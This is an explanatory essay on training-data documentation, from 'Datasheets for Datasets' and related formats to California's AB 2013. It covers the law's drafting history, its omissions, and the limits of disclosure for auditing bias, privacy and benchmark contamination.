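# Training data documentation as an accountability tool: from "Datasheets for Datasets" to California's AB 2013

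## How researchers came to document datasets

AB 2013, a California law written by Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video) to publish a summary of the data they trained it on. The summary only has to be "high-level", a term the law does not define.

The idea of documenting datasets predates California's AB 2013. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces disclosure rules of this kind partly to academics who had pressed for something like nutrition labels for AI. Those academics were thinking less of regulators than of engineers who use a dataset somebody else made and have no way of knowing how it was made.

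A training dataset is the collection of examples from which a model learns. In the simplest set-up, each example has a label, which is treated as the correct answer, and the training software adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. For example, a university lab might copy restaurant reviews from a website covering one city, drop every review shorter than twenty words, and pay three students to mark the rest positive or negative. It then throws out any review on which the students disagree. The resulting dataset is a spreadsheet of 6,000 rows, with columns for the text, star rating, neighbourhood and label.

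An engineer who downloads that file two years later sees 6,000 rows and can't tell from them that short reviews are missing, that the hard cases were discarded, or that all three students grew up in the same town. A model trained on the file still reflects those choices. Its training includes no short reviews and none of the sarcastic ones the students disagreed about, and it learns to separate positive from negative reviews the way those three students did.

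### Datasheets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, as even the simplest electronic component does. A component's datasheet gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Engineers need it because an oddity that looks trivial in a single part can matter a great deal once the part is in a circuit. Gebru and colleagues thought that biased data spreads through a machine learning system in a similar way. One of their examples was an earlier test of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong up to a third of the time on darker-skinned women.

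"Datasheets for Datasets" first circulated as a draft in March 2018, and the final version dates from 2021. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), it has more than fifty questions. They are arranged in seven groups that follow the life of a dataset. The table gives a shortened question from each group, with an answer the restaurant lab might write.

| Group | Sample question | The lab's answer |
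|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did you make it, and who paid? | To train a program that detects opinion; the tourist board paid |
| Composition | Is it a sample of a larger set, and does it represent that set? | A sample of about 9,000 reviews; no, because short and disputed ones are missing |
| Collection process | Did the people in the data know, and did they consent? | No; the lab copied public pages |
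| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What did you remove, and did you keep the raw data? | Short and disputed reviews; the raw files are on a lab server |
| Uses | Which tasks is it unsuitable for? | Anything other than restaurants |
| Distribution | Under what licence do you share it? | Free for research; the website's own terms are unclear |
| Maintenance | Who looks after it? | A doctoral student, until she graduates |

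Datasheets are intended primarily for the people who create datasets and the people who use them, though policy makers, journalists and the individuals whose data is included may also find them valuable. This priority explains why Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the answers, since the questions are meant to make creators think. They ask creators to read the questions on composition and collection before gathering any data. A lab that sees the question about representative samples in time might then decide to keep its short reviews. A program that filled in the form afterwards would save labour, but it would not prompt creators to think about these choices before making them.

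The drafting of "Datasheets for Datasets" offers some lessons for anyone who wants to write questions about datasets into law. Its authors tried early versions on product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the authors spread them across the other sections. They also reworded questions that invited a bare yes or no. On advice from lawyers, they replaced questions that asked outright whether a dataset complied with regulations with questions about facts from which a reader could judge. The January 2020 version also includes a caveat, missing from the final text, that a datasheet is not meant to verify or prove what a dataset contains. A datasheet is only as reliable as whoever wrote it, and the January 2020 version warns that writing a candid one may expose an organisation to legal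 risk.

### What the other formats add

In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) proposed a format for documenting both the people who spoke or wrote the language in a dataset and the people who labelled it. A data statement gives each group's age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social position, where known. It also describes the situation in which people produced the language and identifies the language variety with a standard code, such as "en-US", and a prose description. Bender and Friedman wanted this information because language software works less well for people who differ from those in its training data, and because it picks up unintended associations. They cite a program that scored reviews of Mexican restaurants lower than reviews of other restaurants with similar star ratings, because the word "Mexican" tended to occur near negative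 words in its training text.

For the restaurant lab, a data statement would add a paragraph on the three students, and the lab would probably have to admit that it knows almost nothing about the reviewers. Papers in the field often left out even more basic information. Bender and Friedman cite surveys of two conferences, held in 2009 and 2015, which found that between 33 and 81 per cent of papers did not name the language they studied, apparently always English.

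*The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) proposed a label for datasets that emphasises statistics and is modelled on the panel on food packets. The prototype has seven modules. A person has to write the metadata, provenance and descriptions of the variables, but software can produce much of the rest: basic statistics, plots of one variable against another, synthetic data from a statistical model, and correlations with an outside source such as the census. For the restaurant file, a plot of labels against neighbourhoods might show that negative reviews are concentrated in the poorest districts, and a correlation with census data would confirm it. A datasheet written in prose would mention this pattern only if somebody had thought to check for it.

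The prototype handled only tables with fewer than 10,000 rows. Its designers rated the plots, the statistical model and the outside correlations as the modules that expose most of the underlying data, which matters to any developer that treats its data as a trade secret. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022) describes a second version that moved away from statistics. Practitioners had told the team that they came to a dataset with a purpose in mind and wanted to know what could go wrong when using it for that purpose. In the second version, the user picks an intended use and the label displays alerts for it, coloured by whether a remedy is known. Many of the label's background questions come straight from datasheets. The team still needed access to the data to build a label, so it worked with open datasets.

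Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson developed data cards at Google, where they made 22 of them with 12 teams over two years (*Data Cards*, 2022). People in their studies complained that documents meant to provide transparency were too dense and technical for anyone outside the team. The researchers therefore split each of 31 themes into three layers of questions, so that readers can stop at the depth they need. "Telescope" questions give the overview, such as whether the restaurant file contains information about people. "Periscope" questions add technical detail, such as whether the lab collected the neighbourhood on purpose or a reader can merely infer it. "Microscope" questions cover the human decisions, such as why the lab kept that column and how it might affect the use of the data.

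Pushkarna and colleagues found that high-level "telescope" questions were the easiest to answer but of relatively little use, while detailed "microscope" questions were the hardest to answer and helped people assess risks. This is not encouraging for AB 2013, which requires only a high-level summary. They also saw busy teams copy the finished data card of a similar dataset, along with its errors, and write "N/A" when they were unsure. They limit data cards to readers who can call on technical expertise, and they think members of the public who use a product need a different kind of explanation.

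### What happened when documentation was voluntary

In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested whether a datasheet changes what engineers notice. Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers the same assignment, in which a chain of jewellery shops wants software to detect faces on camera, then recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Each engineer also received 171 photographs, which Boyd had picked so that 71 per cent appeared to show men and 89 per cent white people. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, received a datasheet as well. The engineers worked for about 25 minutes, thinking aloud, and did not know that the study was about ethics.

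Seven of the eleven engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem unprompted, compared with four of the twelve without one. The other eight without a datasheet all named a problem in the interview afterwards, five of them only when Boyd asked directly about ethical or legal issues. So they knew about such problems but had not raised them while they worked. Two engineers with a datasheet first voiced a concern when they read that the people in the photographs might not have agreed to publication, although the datasheet did not present this as an ethical issue. One engineer who was given a datasheet never opened it, and was the only one of the 23 participants who raised no issue at any point.

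The sample was small. If datasheets made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide in their favour about 15 per cent of the time (by Fisher's exact test), so the result is only suggestive. Boyd also wrote the datasheet, and openly acknowledged in it that the pictures were mostly of white men. A company describing its own product has less reason to be so frank.

There is much more evidence on whether people write such documents at all. Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models and datasets, provides a template for a "dataset card". *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on the platform in March 2023. About 42 per cent had no card and another 27 per cent had an empty one, while the 30.9 per cent whose cards had some content accounted for 95.0 per cent of all downloads. Among the hundred most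 downloaded datasets, 86.0 per cent of cards had all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9 per cent of cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. The study cannot establish whether good documentation attracts users or popular datasets attract careful authors.

A dataset card can have every section filled in and still include little about the data's social impact, biases and limitations. In the cards for the top hundred datasets, the section on those subjects made up 2.1 per cent of the text, while the sections describing the data and its structure made up about 70 per cent. The test for completeness was also generous, because Yang and colleagues used software that checked only for the standard headings and some text beneath them.

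*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025), which first appeared in conference proceedings in 2023, applied a stricter test and found much worse results. It checked 25 popular datasets from each of four repositories for a list of individual facts, drawn mostly from datasheets. Very few of the 100 datasets had even half of the facts that applied to them. Ninety-five had a description of earlier uses, but only two mentioned a use to avoid. Of the datasets about people, roughly one in twenty had any information on consent. Three of the Nutrition Label's modules (the paired plots, the statistical model and the outside correlations) did not appear in the documentation of any dataset.

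In that study, links to papers that use the dataset were present for 92 per cent of the sample on Hugging Face and all of it at the UC Irvine repository, but for none on the other two sites, Kaggle and OpenML. Rondina and colleagues attribute such differences to whether a repository's own form has a field for the information. This is encouraging for anyone drafting a mandate, because it suggests that people will fill in a field if they are given one.

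More recent work shows little change. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) again found that more popular datasets have better cards. It also found that datasets labelled by crowdworkers tend to have less complete cards (a rank correlation of −0.384, on a scale from −1 to 1), even though Bender and Friedman wanted annotators described. The paper is mainly about software that writes the cards automatically, which Gebru and colleagues had advised against. Documentation of models is also uneven. Of the 100 Hugging Face model cards that *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers, over 90 per cent described the model's architecture, but about 20 per cent included anything on how to interpret its behaviour.

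A common documentation standard is still being developed. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) draws on a proposed "zero draft" from September 2025, with one template for datasets and another for models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommended in October 2026 that organisations add a training dataset to their registers only if it has a datasheet, but this is still only advice eight years after the first draft of *Datasheets for Datasets*.

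### From one dataset to the web

All four formats assume that someone deliberately created the dataset. Even then, documenting it takes a lot of work. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* provides full datasheets and nutrition labels for three widely used datasets, but concludes that this approach would not scale to a larger collection with limited resources and switches to a shorter "data brief".

A language model's training data is harder to document when it comes from much of the public web. A lab can ask three students how old they are, but it cannot ask everyone who has ever posted a comment. Gebru and colleagues conceded in 2020 that people who copy data from websites cannot get demographic details from individuals or ask for their consent. Bender and Friedman also accept that precise demographics may be unavailable for web text, and think it better to state the gap than to ignore it. That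 advice is sensible when one field is missing, but for a web-scale collection most of the fields may be blank.

BookCorpus is an example of a dataset that was documented late. Researchers at the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected it in the mid-2010s from Smashwords, a site for self-published e-books, to match passages in books with scenes in films. It later became training text for two influential families of language models, Google's BERT and OpenAI's early GPT models. Its makers had published only a short description and six summary statistics, including a count of 11,038 books. In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) answered every question on the datasheet for BookCorpus, about six years after it was collected.

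The collection of 11,038 books contained at most 7,185 different ones, because 2,930 titles appeared more than once, six of them five times. Ninety-eight files were empty. Romance made up 26.1 per cent of the collection, against 16.0 per cent of the books listed on Smashwords in 2021. The same sentence, an instruction to readers who had not bought the book to purchase their own copy, appeared 788 times, and more than a hundred books carried notices forbidding redistribution even for non-commercial purposes. The writers had not consented. One of them told a journalist who had explained what happened that "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book".

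Bandy and Vincent found the duplicates with simple tools, comparing file names and running a standard utility that shows where two files differ. Anyone with the files could have done the same in 2015, before the models that used them spread. But some details could not be recovered. The datasheet gives "unknown" for when the data was collected, who collected it and whether the raw text survives, and Bandy and Vincent could not be sure they had the same version that was used to train BERT.

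They also needed luck, because BookCorpus was no longer publicly available. They got the original files through a security hole in its makers' website, which they reported. The dataset was also small enough to inspect, at just under a billion words. Shen and colleagues observe that the training data of proprietary models are often secret. Only the developer can write a datasheet for such data.

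## How the research reached AB 2013, and what the law left out

AB 2013 requires developers to publish documentation of their training data. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2024. It added section 3110, which defines terms, and section 3111, which contains the publication requirement, to California's Civil Code.

### Who must publish, and why

Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* reproduces the duty in full. A developer must post documentation about a generative AI system's training data on its website before Californians can use the system, whether free or paid. It must do so again before each "substantial modification", meaning a new version or other update that materially changes what the system does or how well it does it. The deadline was 1 January 2026 for systems already on the market that were released since the start of 2022.

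CalMatters' *AB 2013* (2024), a record of the bill and all its drafts, includes the definitions. A developer can be a company, a person, or a state or local agency. Training includes testing, validating and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller set of examples), so a developer must also document data it used only for tests. It is less clear who is responsible when more than one developer works on a model. The Assembly's final analysis describes the duty as limited to the original developer, even if somebody else fine-tunes the model later. But the enacted definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a system for the public, and fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification.

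The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security, such as detecting intrusions or fraud, and systems whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in national airspace. It also exempts national security, military and defence systems that only a federal body can use. A developer's affiliates and a hospital's medical staff do not count as "members of the public", so a program that drafts notes solely for hospital doctors needs no documentation.

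Irwin told an Assembly committee on 30 April 2024 that consumers' confidence in AI had not grown as fast as the industry's use of it (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024). She argued that people could use the documentation to decide whether to trust a system, compare it with its competitors, or guard against its shortcomings. She was thinking of customers, whereas Gebru and colleagues had designed datasheets mainly for engineers.

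### The twelve items beside a datasheet

The law requires every summary to cover twelve items. The table pairs each item with the closest datasheet question, and ends with datasheet questions that have no counterpart in the law.

| AB 2013 item | Nearest datasheet question | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Who created the dataset, and for whom? | Match |
| 2. How the datasets further the system's intended purpose | Why did you make the dataset? | Match, but about the AI system |
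| 3. Number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers | How many examples are there? | Match, less exact |
| 4. Types of labels, or general characteristics of unlabelled data | What does each example consist of, and does it have a label? | Match, less detailed |
| 5. Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent | Do third parties restrict use of the data? | Mostly new |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | None | New |
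| 7. Whether they include personal information | Can a reader identify individuals? | Match |
| 8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information (facts about groups of consumers, with identities removed) | None | New |
| 9. Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and for what purpose | What cleaning did you do? | Match, less detailed |
| 10. When collection took place, and whether it continues | Over what period did you collect the data? | Match |
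| 11. When the developer first used the datasets | None | New |
| 12. Whether the developer used synthetic data | None | New |
| No item | Did the people in the data consent? | Missing |
| No item | Who collected and labelled the data, and what did you pay them? | Missing |
| No item | Which tasks is the dataset suitable or unsuitable for? | Missing |
| No item | Is it representative, and what errors or biases does it have? | Missing |
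| No item | Who maintains and corrects it? | Missing |

Many of the differences between datasheets and AB 2013 documentation come from who writes them. The maker of a dataset writes a datasheet for the next engineer who uses it, while AB 2013 documentation comes from a company that may have trained its product on dozens of datasets made by other people. That company has to state how it got them, a question that hardly arises for someone who made the data. Datasheets already include questions about intellectual property licences and restrictions, but AB 2013 also requires the developer to disclose whether the contents themselves are protected.

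Irwin's first draft included the item on synthetic data, which is artificial data generated to resemble real data. Assembly staff later justified the item on the grounds that a model trained on the output of AI models can amplify their errors until its own output becomes useless, a problem known as model collapse. Few datasets contained machine-written text when Gebru and colleagues wrote their questions.

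Of the topics the law left out, maintenance probably matters least, because a developer has to publish the documentation again after every substantial modification. The omission of consent is more serious, because a developer must disclose that its data includes personal information but not whether anyone agreed to its use. The California Labor Federation supported the bill, saying it would help the public deal with "nonconsensual personal information" and biased training data, although the law's list of required disclosures has no item on consent or bias.

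The restaurant lab from the previous section could meet all twelve requirements without mentioning its three students. For item 4, it would write that the labels are "positive" and "negative". For item 9, it could truthfully write that it had cleaned the data to improve the quality of the labels, and leave out that it had thrown away every review on which the students disagreed. Rondina and colleagues found that voluntary documentation rarely covers consent or uses to avoid. A legal requirement could have helped most on these questions, but AB 2013 does not require developers to answer them.

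### What links the research to the law

It is tempting to conclude from the table that Irwin's office worked from a datasheet. The public record does not show that.

The most direct link between the research and the law is the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 25 June. Staff quoted two works on documentation at length. The first was the CLeAR (comparable, legible, actionable and robust) Documentation Framework, published by Harvard's Shorenstein Center. Its lead author, Kasia Chmielinski, had also led the paper on the second Dataset Nutrition Label, so the work of at least one creator of an earlier format reached the legislature. In the quoted passage, Chmielinski and colleagues argue that documentation makes dataset creators reflect on their decisions, helps the public judge whether a system is appropriate, and helps establish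 who is responsible when it causes harm.

In the second, a December 2023 article in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, Hardinges and colleagues argue that researchers need to know what is in training data to deal with bias and harmful content, and that lawmakers need to know whether it includes personal or copyrighted material. They repeat an earlier finding that many companies do not document their training data even internally, for fear of what they would find. They also note that OpenAI had declined to describe the data behind GPT-4, citing competition and safety. These points support making documentation compulsory, which "Datasheets for Datasets" had not argued for.

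CLeAR appeared on 21 May 2024, almost four months after Irwin introduced the bill and one day after the Assembly passed it. All twelve subjects were in the bill by then, so Senate staff were using CLeAR to justify an existing list. Hardinges and colleagues published seven weeks before the bill was introduced, so they could have influenced it, but nothing in the legislative record indicates that they did.

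The first version of the bill, in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024), has no preamble and mentions no research. It required developers to describe each dataset's source, categories of data, collection period and dates of use, and to say whether they had bought or licensed it or found it in the public domain. It also required a statement on synthetic data. Irwin's amendments of 22 April added purpose, size, personal information and cleaning, which made the list look much more like a datasheet. The record does not show who suggested these additions.

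A few days later, staff of the Assembly's privacy committee wrote their own analysis, *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). Its footnotes cite newspapers, a study of abusive images in a training set and a post on the web forum LessWrong, but nothing on documentation. Neither committee's analysis mentions datasheets. The closest reference in the Assembly analysis is a letter from Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, which said that "multi-factor AI transparency models" all included disclosure of datasets. The group did not name the models.

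That leaves the Transparency Coalition, a non-profit that campaigned for the bill. Its chairman, Rob Eleveld, was Irwin's main witness in April. In CalMatters' transcript, he cites a definition of transparency from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and nobody mentions datasheets in the discussion of the bill. According to the coalition's article *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom’s desk*, its founders worked closely with the bill's sponsors and offered suggestions, which the article does not specify.

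The coalition certainly knew of the research by the time Newsom had signed the bill. The Transparency Coalition's *AI Transparency For the Greater Good* offers developers a template and mentions data cards, nutrition labels and "Datasets for Datasheets" (sic) as alternatives. It promotes its template as the only one that fully complies with AB 2013. That is doubtful, because none of the template's sixteen fields covers aggregate consumer information and the only field on processing is about anonymising personal data. In other respects the template goes beyond the law, because a developer would fill it in for each dataset and state whether people had opted in to the use of their personal information.

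The evidence suggests that documentation researchers supplied arguments that helped the bill through the Senate. Their ideas may also have reached its text, through the coalition or some other route. But the drafters could have arrived at the same requirements on their own, since anyone who wanted to know about a dataset would probably ask where it came from, how big it is and whether it contains personal information.

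### How the drafts lost detail

The bill was most demanding between 22 April and 2 May 2024. CalMatters' record includes the April wording and everything that replaced it.

| Subject | Draft of 22 April | Enacted text | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of disclosure | "A description of each dataset" | "A high-level summary of the datasets" | 2 May |
| Size | Number of data points | Number, which "may be in general ranges" | 17 June |
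| Merged datasets | Full disclosures for each original dataset | No rule | 17 June |
| Contents | Definition of each category, with format and "sample values" | Types of labels, or general characteristics | 19 August |
| Cleaning | A description, with its purpose | Whether there was any, with its purpose | 19 August |
| Dates of use | First and last | First only | By 19 August |

The enacted text requires nothing as concrete as "sample values," which would have let readers see what the data was like. The restaurant lab, for example, might have printed a review with its star rating and label, and an engineer could have noticed that the review was long and unambiguous.

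The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed the 2 May change, which replaced the description of each dataset with a high-level summary, and Irwin agreed to it. The committee accepted that each description might not be a trade secret on its own, but worried that together they could "allow competitors to infer the precise data" behind a system. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of industry groups, had argued that a developer's choice of datasets is itself proprietary. At the hearing, its representative thanked the committee for dropping the description of each dataset but asked for further changes.

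Eleveld replied that most trade secrets lie in how a company processes its data. The Transparency Coalition's *California's Training Data Transparency Act moves to Senate floor* reports that his co-founder, Jai Jaisimha, continued the argument before the Senate committee in June. Jaisimha said that generative models are mostly trained on the same data, and asked why companies announce their licensing deals so prominently if the data is a secret. That is a fair point about the deals companies choose to publicise, but it doesn't show that they would be as willing to reveal the rest. Eleveld's argument also implied, awkwardly, that the most sensitive item on the list was the description of data cleaning, which the legislature cut in August.

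Industry groups had other objections. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that anyone could tell from a model's training data how well it performs a particular task. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that the words "but not be limited to" left companies unsure what else they had to publish. The final law kept those words, so its twelve items are formally a minimum.

The August amendments also narrowed the bill from all AI to generative AI. The Labor Federation had wanted information about systems that help decide whom to hire or how to rate an employee, but many of these only predict or score, so the law would no longer cover them. The number of organisations listed as opponents fell from eleven in late June to three on 20 August. Most of those that dropped off represented insurers, banks and other businesses outside the technology industry, so the narrower scope may have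 mattered more to them than the loss of detail. The final votes were 38 to 0 in the Senate and 75 to 0 in the Assembly.

The amendments also strengthened the bill in at least one respect. The June version would have let developers of systems from before 2025 report that they could not find the information, if they described how they had searched for it. The enacted law has no such exception, although it does not cover systems from before 2022.

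No draft of the bill prescribed a format. Oakland Privacy, which supported the bill, had warned about this in April. The group wrote that highly technical disclosures would be enough if Irwin wanted engineers to check on one another, but that ordinary readers would find them useless unless the law specified how to present the information. The layers in Pushkarna and colleagues' data cards addressed the same problem. AB 2013 is meant for consumers, but it has no rules on layout, length or units. It does not define a "data point", so one developer can count documents and another can count tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes. Irwin intended consumers to be able to compare developers, but they could not do so from those numbers.

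### One summary for all the datasets

Ranges and missing samples make a description vaguer, but the change from "each dataset" to "the datasets" is a bigger problem because it separates facts that a reader needs to see together.

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on restaurant reviews from the public web, a licensed newspaper archive, and its own customers' messages. Under the April draft, it would have published a description of each, and a reader would have learned that the messages contain personal information, that the archive is under licence and that the reviews are not. Under the enacted text, the company can publish one summary, which might accurately state that the data comes from a publisher, the public web and users, that some of it is licensed, and that it includes personal information. A reader couldn't tell from this summary which source contains the personal information, or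 whether the company had a licence for that source.

Yes-or-no items also become less informative as the number of datasets grows, because one dataset with personal information is enough to make the answer "yes" for the whole collection. If each dataset independently has a probability *p* of containing personal information, the probability that a summary of *n* datasets must answer "yes" is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For example, if *p* is 20 per cent, the probability is 89 per cent for ten datasets and 99.9 per cent for thirty. Large developers draw on many sources, so nearly all of them can be expected to answer "yes". A consumer who compares two such summaries cannot tell from that item which company was more careful.

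A description of each dataset would also let readers apply what they already know about it. In its case for the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the Stanford Internet Observatory's discovery of 3,226 suspected entries of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a widely used collection of images from the web. Anyone aware of that finding could search a list of named datasets for LAION-5B and know which models to worry about. A summary that refers only to "publicly available images" would not let them identify those models. Item 1 requires "the sources or owners of the datasets", but the law does not define how specific a high-level summary of them has to be.

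AB 2013 also does not define "dataset." In *California's AB 2013*, a commentary on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Tene reads the term broadly, as any item used to train the system. That reading brings more material under the law but does not settle where one dataset ends and the next begins. The rule on merged datasets would have helped by requiring a developer that added BookCorpus to a larger collection of text to make separate disclosures for BookCorpus. The enacted law lets the developer describe the combined collection instead.

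The committee was right that facts about datasets reveal more in combination, but researchers and consumers need the combination as much as competitors do. If the worry was that rivals could copy a developer's data mix, a milder remedy would have been to keep a description of each dataset and give only approximate quantities, which would have hidden the proportions. The June amendments allowed ranges, but the separate descriptions had already been removed, and no later draft restored them.

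## What documentation lets an auditor check: bias, privacy, contamination and safety

Some checks on training data need only a short description, and others need the data itself. Shen and colleagues sort disclosures into levels by how much of the data an outsider can see. The table applies these levels to the restaurant lab's reviews.

| Level of disclosure | What an outsider gets | With the restaurant file |
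|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | Facts about the data and how the developer got it | A datasheet, or an AB 2013 summary |
| Membership access | A yes or no on whether a given item is in the data | A diner pastes in her review and learns whether the lab has it |
| Samples | Part of the data | Two hundred rows, picked at random |
| Full dataset | All the data from at least one stage of development | All 6,000 rows |

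AB 2013 requires developers only to describe their training data. Shen and colleagues identified the least disclosure that would achieve each aim of disclosure laws and found that several aims need more than the laws require, a shortfall they call the specification gap. They also warn that outsiders can rarely confirm a description by studying the finished model. A model can learn from a text without ever reproducing it, and querying the model can't show whether the people in the data consented.

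### Bias

A list of sources and filters can help an auditor work out whose language a dataset leaves out, which was Bender and Friedman's concern. For example, Google trained its T5 language models on the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, a collection of 365 million English web documents. C4's makers started with a copy of the web from April 2019 and applied a series of filters. One filter discarded every document that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them.

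*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version that skipped this filter, using a program that estimates each document's dialect. By its estimates, the filter removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English. The program was trained on tweets, so it may have misclassified some swearing as dialect, which would exaggerate the gap. But the filter was clearly crude, because only 31 per cent of a sample of removed documents belonged to groups that were largely sexual, and the rest included texts on medicine and law.

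Under AB 2013, C4's makers could have written that their data came from the public web and that they had removed offensive language. A reader could not have learned from these true statements that some dialects had lost far more text than others. Dodge and colleagues knew which filter to test because C4's makers had also described their filters and released the code. The test also required the documents that the filter had removed. Since C4 does not contain them, even the highest level of disclosure, releasing the full dataset, would not have been enough.

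Lists of sources are also of limited use without quantities. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), C4's multilingual version covers 101 languages but has 600,000 tokens of Javanese, compared with 2.7 trillion of English. A developer that trained on it could truthfully list Javanese as a training language. Shen and colleagues think an auditor needs a large random sample or the full dataset to judge whether data represents a population.

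More basically, they object that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. A developer with few Javanese pages can give each of them more weight during training, and one with balanced data can still make later choices that bias the model. If they are right, an auditor who cares about how a model treats people should start by testing the model.

In July 2026, a group of AI researchers and two organisations, including the Center for AI and Digital Policy, filed a brief defending California's AB 2013 in a federal appeals court. They argued that undisclosed training data can conceal bias, personal information, benchmark contamination and illegal material, and that these problems "cannot be reliably assessed from model outputs alone" (MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026)).

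An auditor seems able to detect some bias from a model's answers alone, but needs the training data to look for a cause. Dodge and colleagues gave a model built on T5 294,000 questions that each made it choose between people of two ethnicities, such as whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was a bad driver. The model tended to favour Jewish people and disfavour Arab people. The researchers then looked for a cause in C4, the dataset used to train T5. Of the emotionally loaded words that appeared near "Jewish" in C4, 73.2 per cent were positive, compared with 65.7 per cent near "Arab".

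Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove C4 caused the bias. But the gap was 4.5 percentage points in *New York Times* articles, and there was none in Al Jazeera articles. A developer could therefore start reducing the bias by reconsidering its choice of sources, and an auditor with a detailed list of those sources would know which ones to check first.

### Privacy

AB 2013's yes-or-no item on personal information uses a broad definition. According to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, the definition covers browsing history and inferences about a person's preferences, as well as names and addresses.

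When developers disclose whether their training data includes personal information, a customer who wants a system trained on none can rule out those whose developers report some. The disclosure is much less useful to a woman who once described an illness on a web forum under her own name and wants to know whether a chatbot was trained on her post. To find out, she would need membership access, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires it.

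She could ask the chatbot about herself, but its answer would be weak evidence of whether her post was in the training data. A chatbot may not repeat a post it was trained on. Even a word-for-word match would not be conclusive. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models completed passages that were not in their training data by stitching together fragments of other texts.

Membership access also has problems. An exact-match search would miss her post if the developer had stored a translation or a paraphrase, while a looser search would sometimes return a match based on somebody else's post. Shen and colleagues add that access is costly and could reveal how a developer builds its datasets. A public search tool could also harm privacy by letting a stranger check whether the woman had written about her illness.

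Even a reliable "yes" would be of limited use to the woman without a right to act on it. The Assembly privacy committee's staff told legislators in 2024 that a developer could remove data from a trained model only by retraining it from scratch. At best, she might keep her post out of the next model.

Developers can reduce the risk by removing personal details before training, but they may describe how they did so only in general terms. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam's developer removed duplicate text, which lowers the risk that a model memorises it. The developer also used automated filters to remove sensitive personal information from all its pretraining data (the bulk of the training text, which a model learns from first). The passage on filtering has no figures for how much the filters removed or how often they failed. An auditor would need those figures, or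 a sample of the filtered text to search for names and phone numbers.

### Benchmark contamination

Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. If a model's training data contains the questions, a problem called contamination, the model may reproduce memorized answers. OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and said there was no contamination. Others then found that GPT-4 solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems they tried and none of the more recent ones.

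In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024), Zhang, Klyman and colleagues argue that developers who publish a benchmark score should also report how much of the benchmark was in the model's training data. They examined one leading model from each of 30 developers, all with published scores on public benchmarks. Nine developers had released enough information for readers to interpret the scores. Four had released their training data, and five had published figures on the overlap or a description of how they removed test questions.

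Shen and colleagues reported in January 2026 that no legislation on generative AI yet aimed to prevent contamination. The closest rule they found was the European Union's requirement that data for high-risk systems be as free of errors as possible, which would apply to contamination only if a leaked test question counts as an error.

AB 2013 does not require developers to disclose whether their training data overlaps with benchmarks. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), also counts testing as training, so a reader who sees a benchmark in a summary cannot tell whether the developer tested the model on it or trained the model on its answers.

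The Assembly privacy committee's staff had suggested a way to avoid this. They pointed to another bill, which defined training as exposing AI to data in order to change how it turns inputs into outputs, and proposed dealing with test data elsewhere in AB 2013. The legislature kept the broader definition.

This is a missed opportunity, because a description alone could help more with contamination than with the other problems. A developer could publish the percentage of each benchmark's questions that appear in its training data without revealing much else about that data. Readers would have to trust the figure, though they could check individual questions if the developer let them look up whether a given text is in the data.

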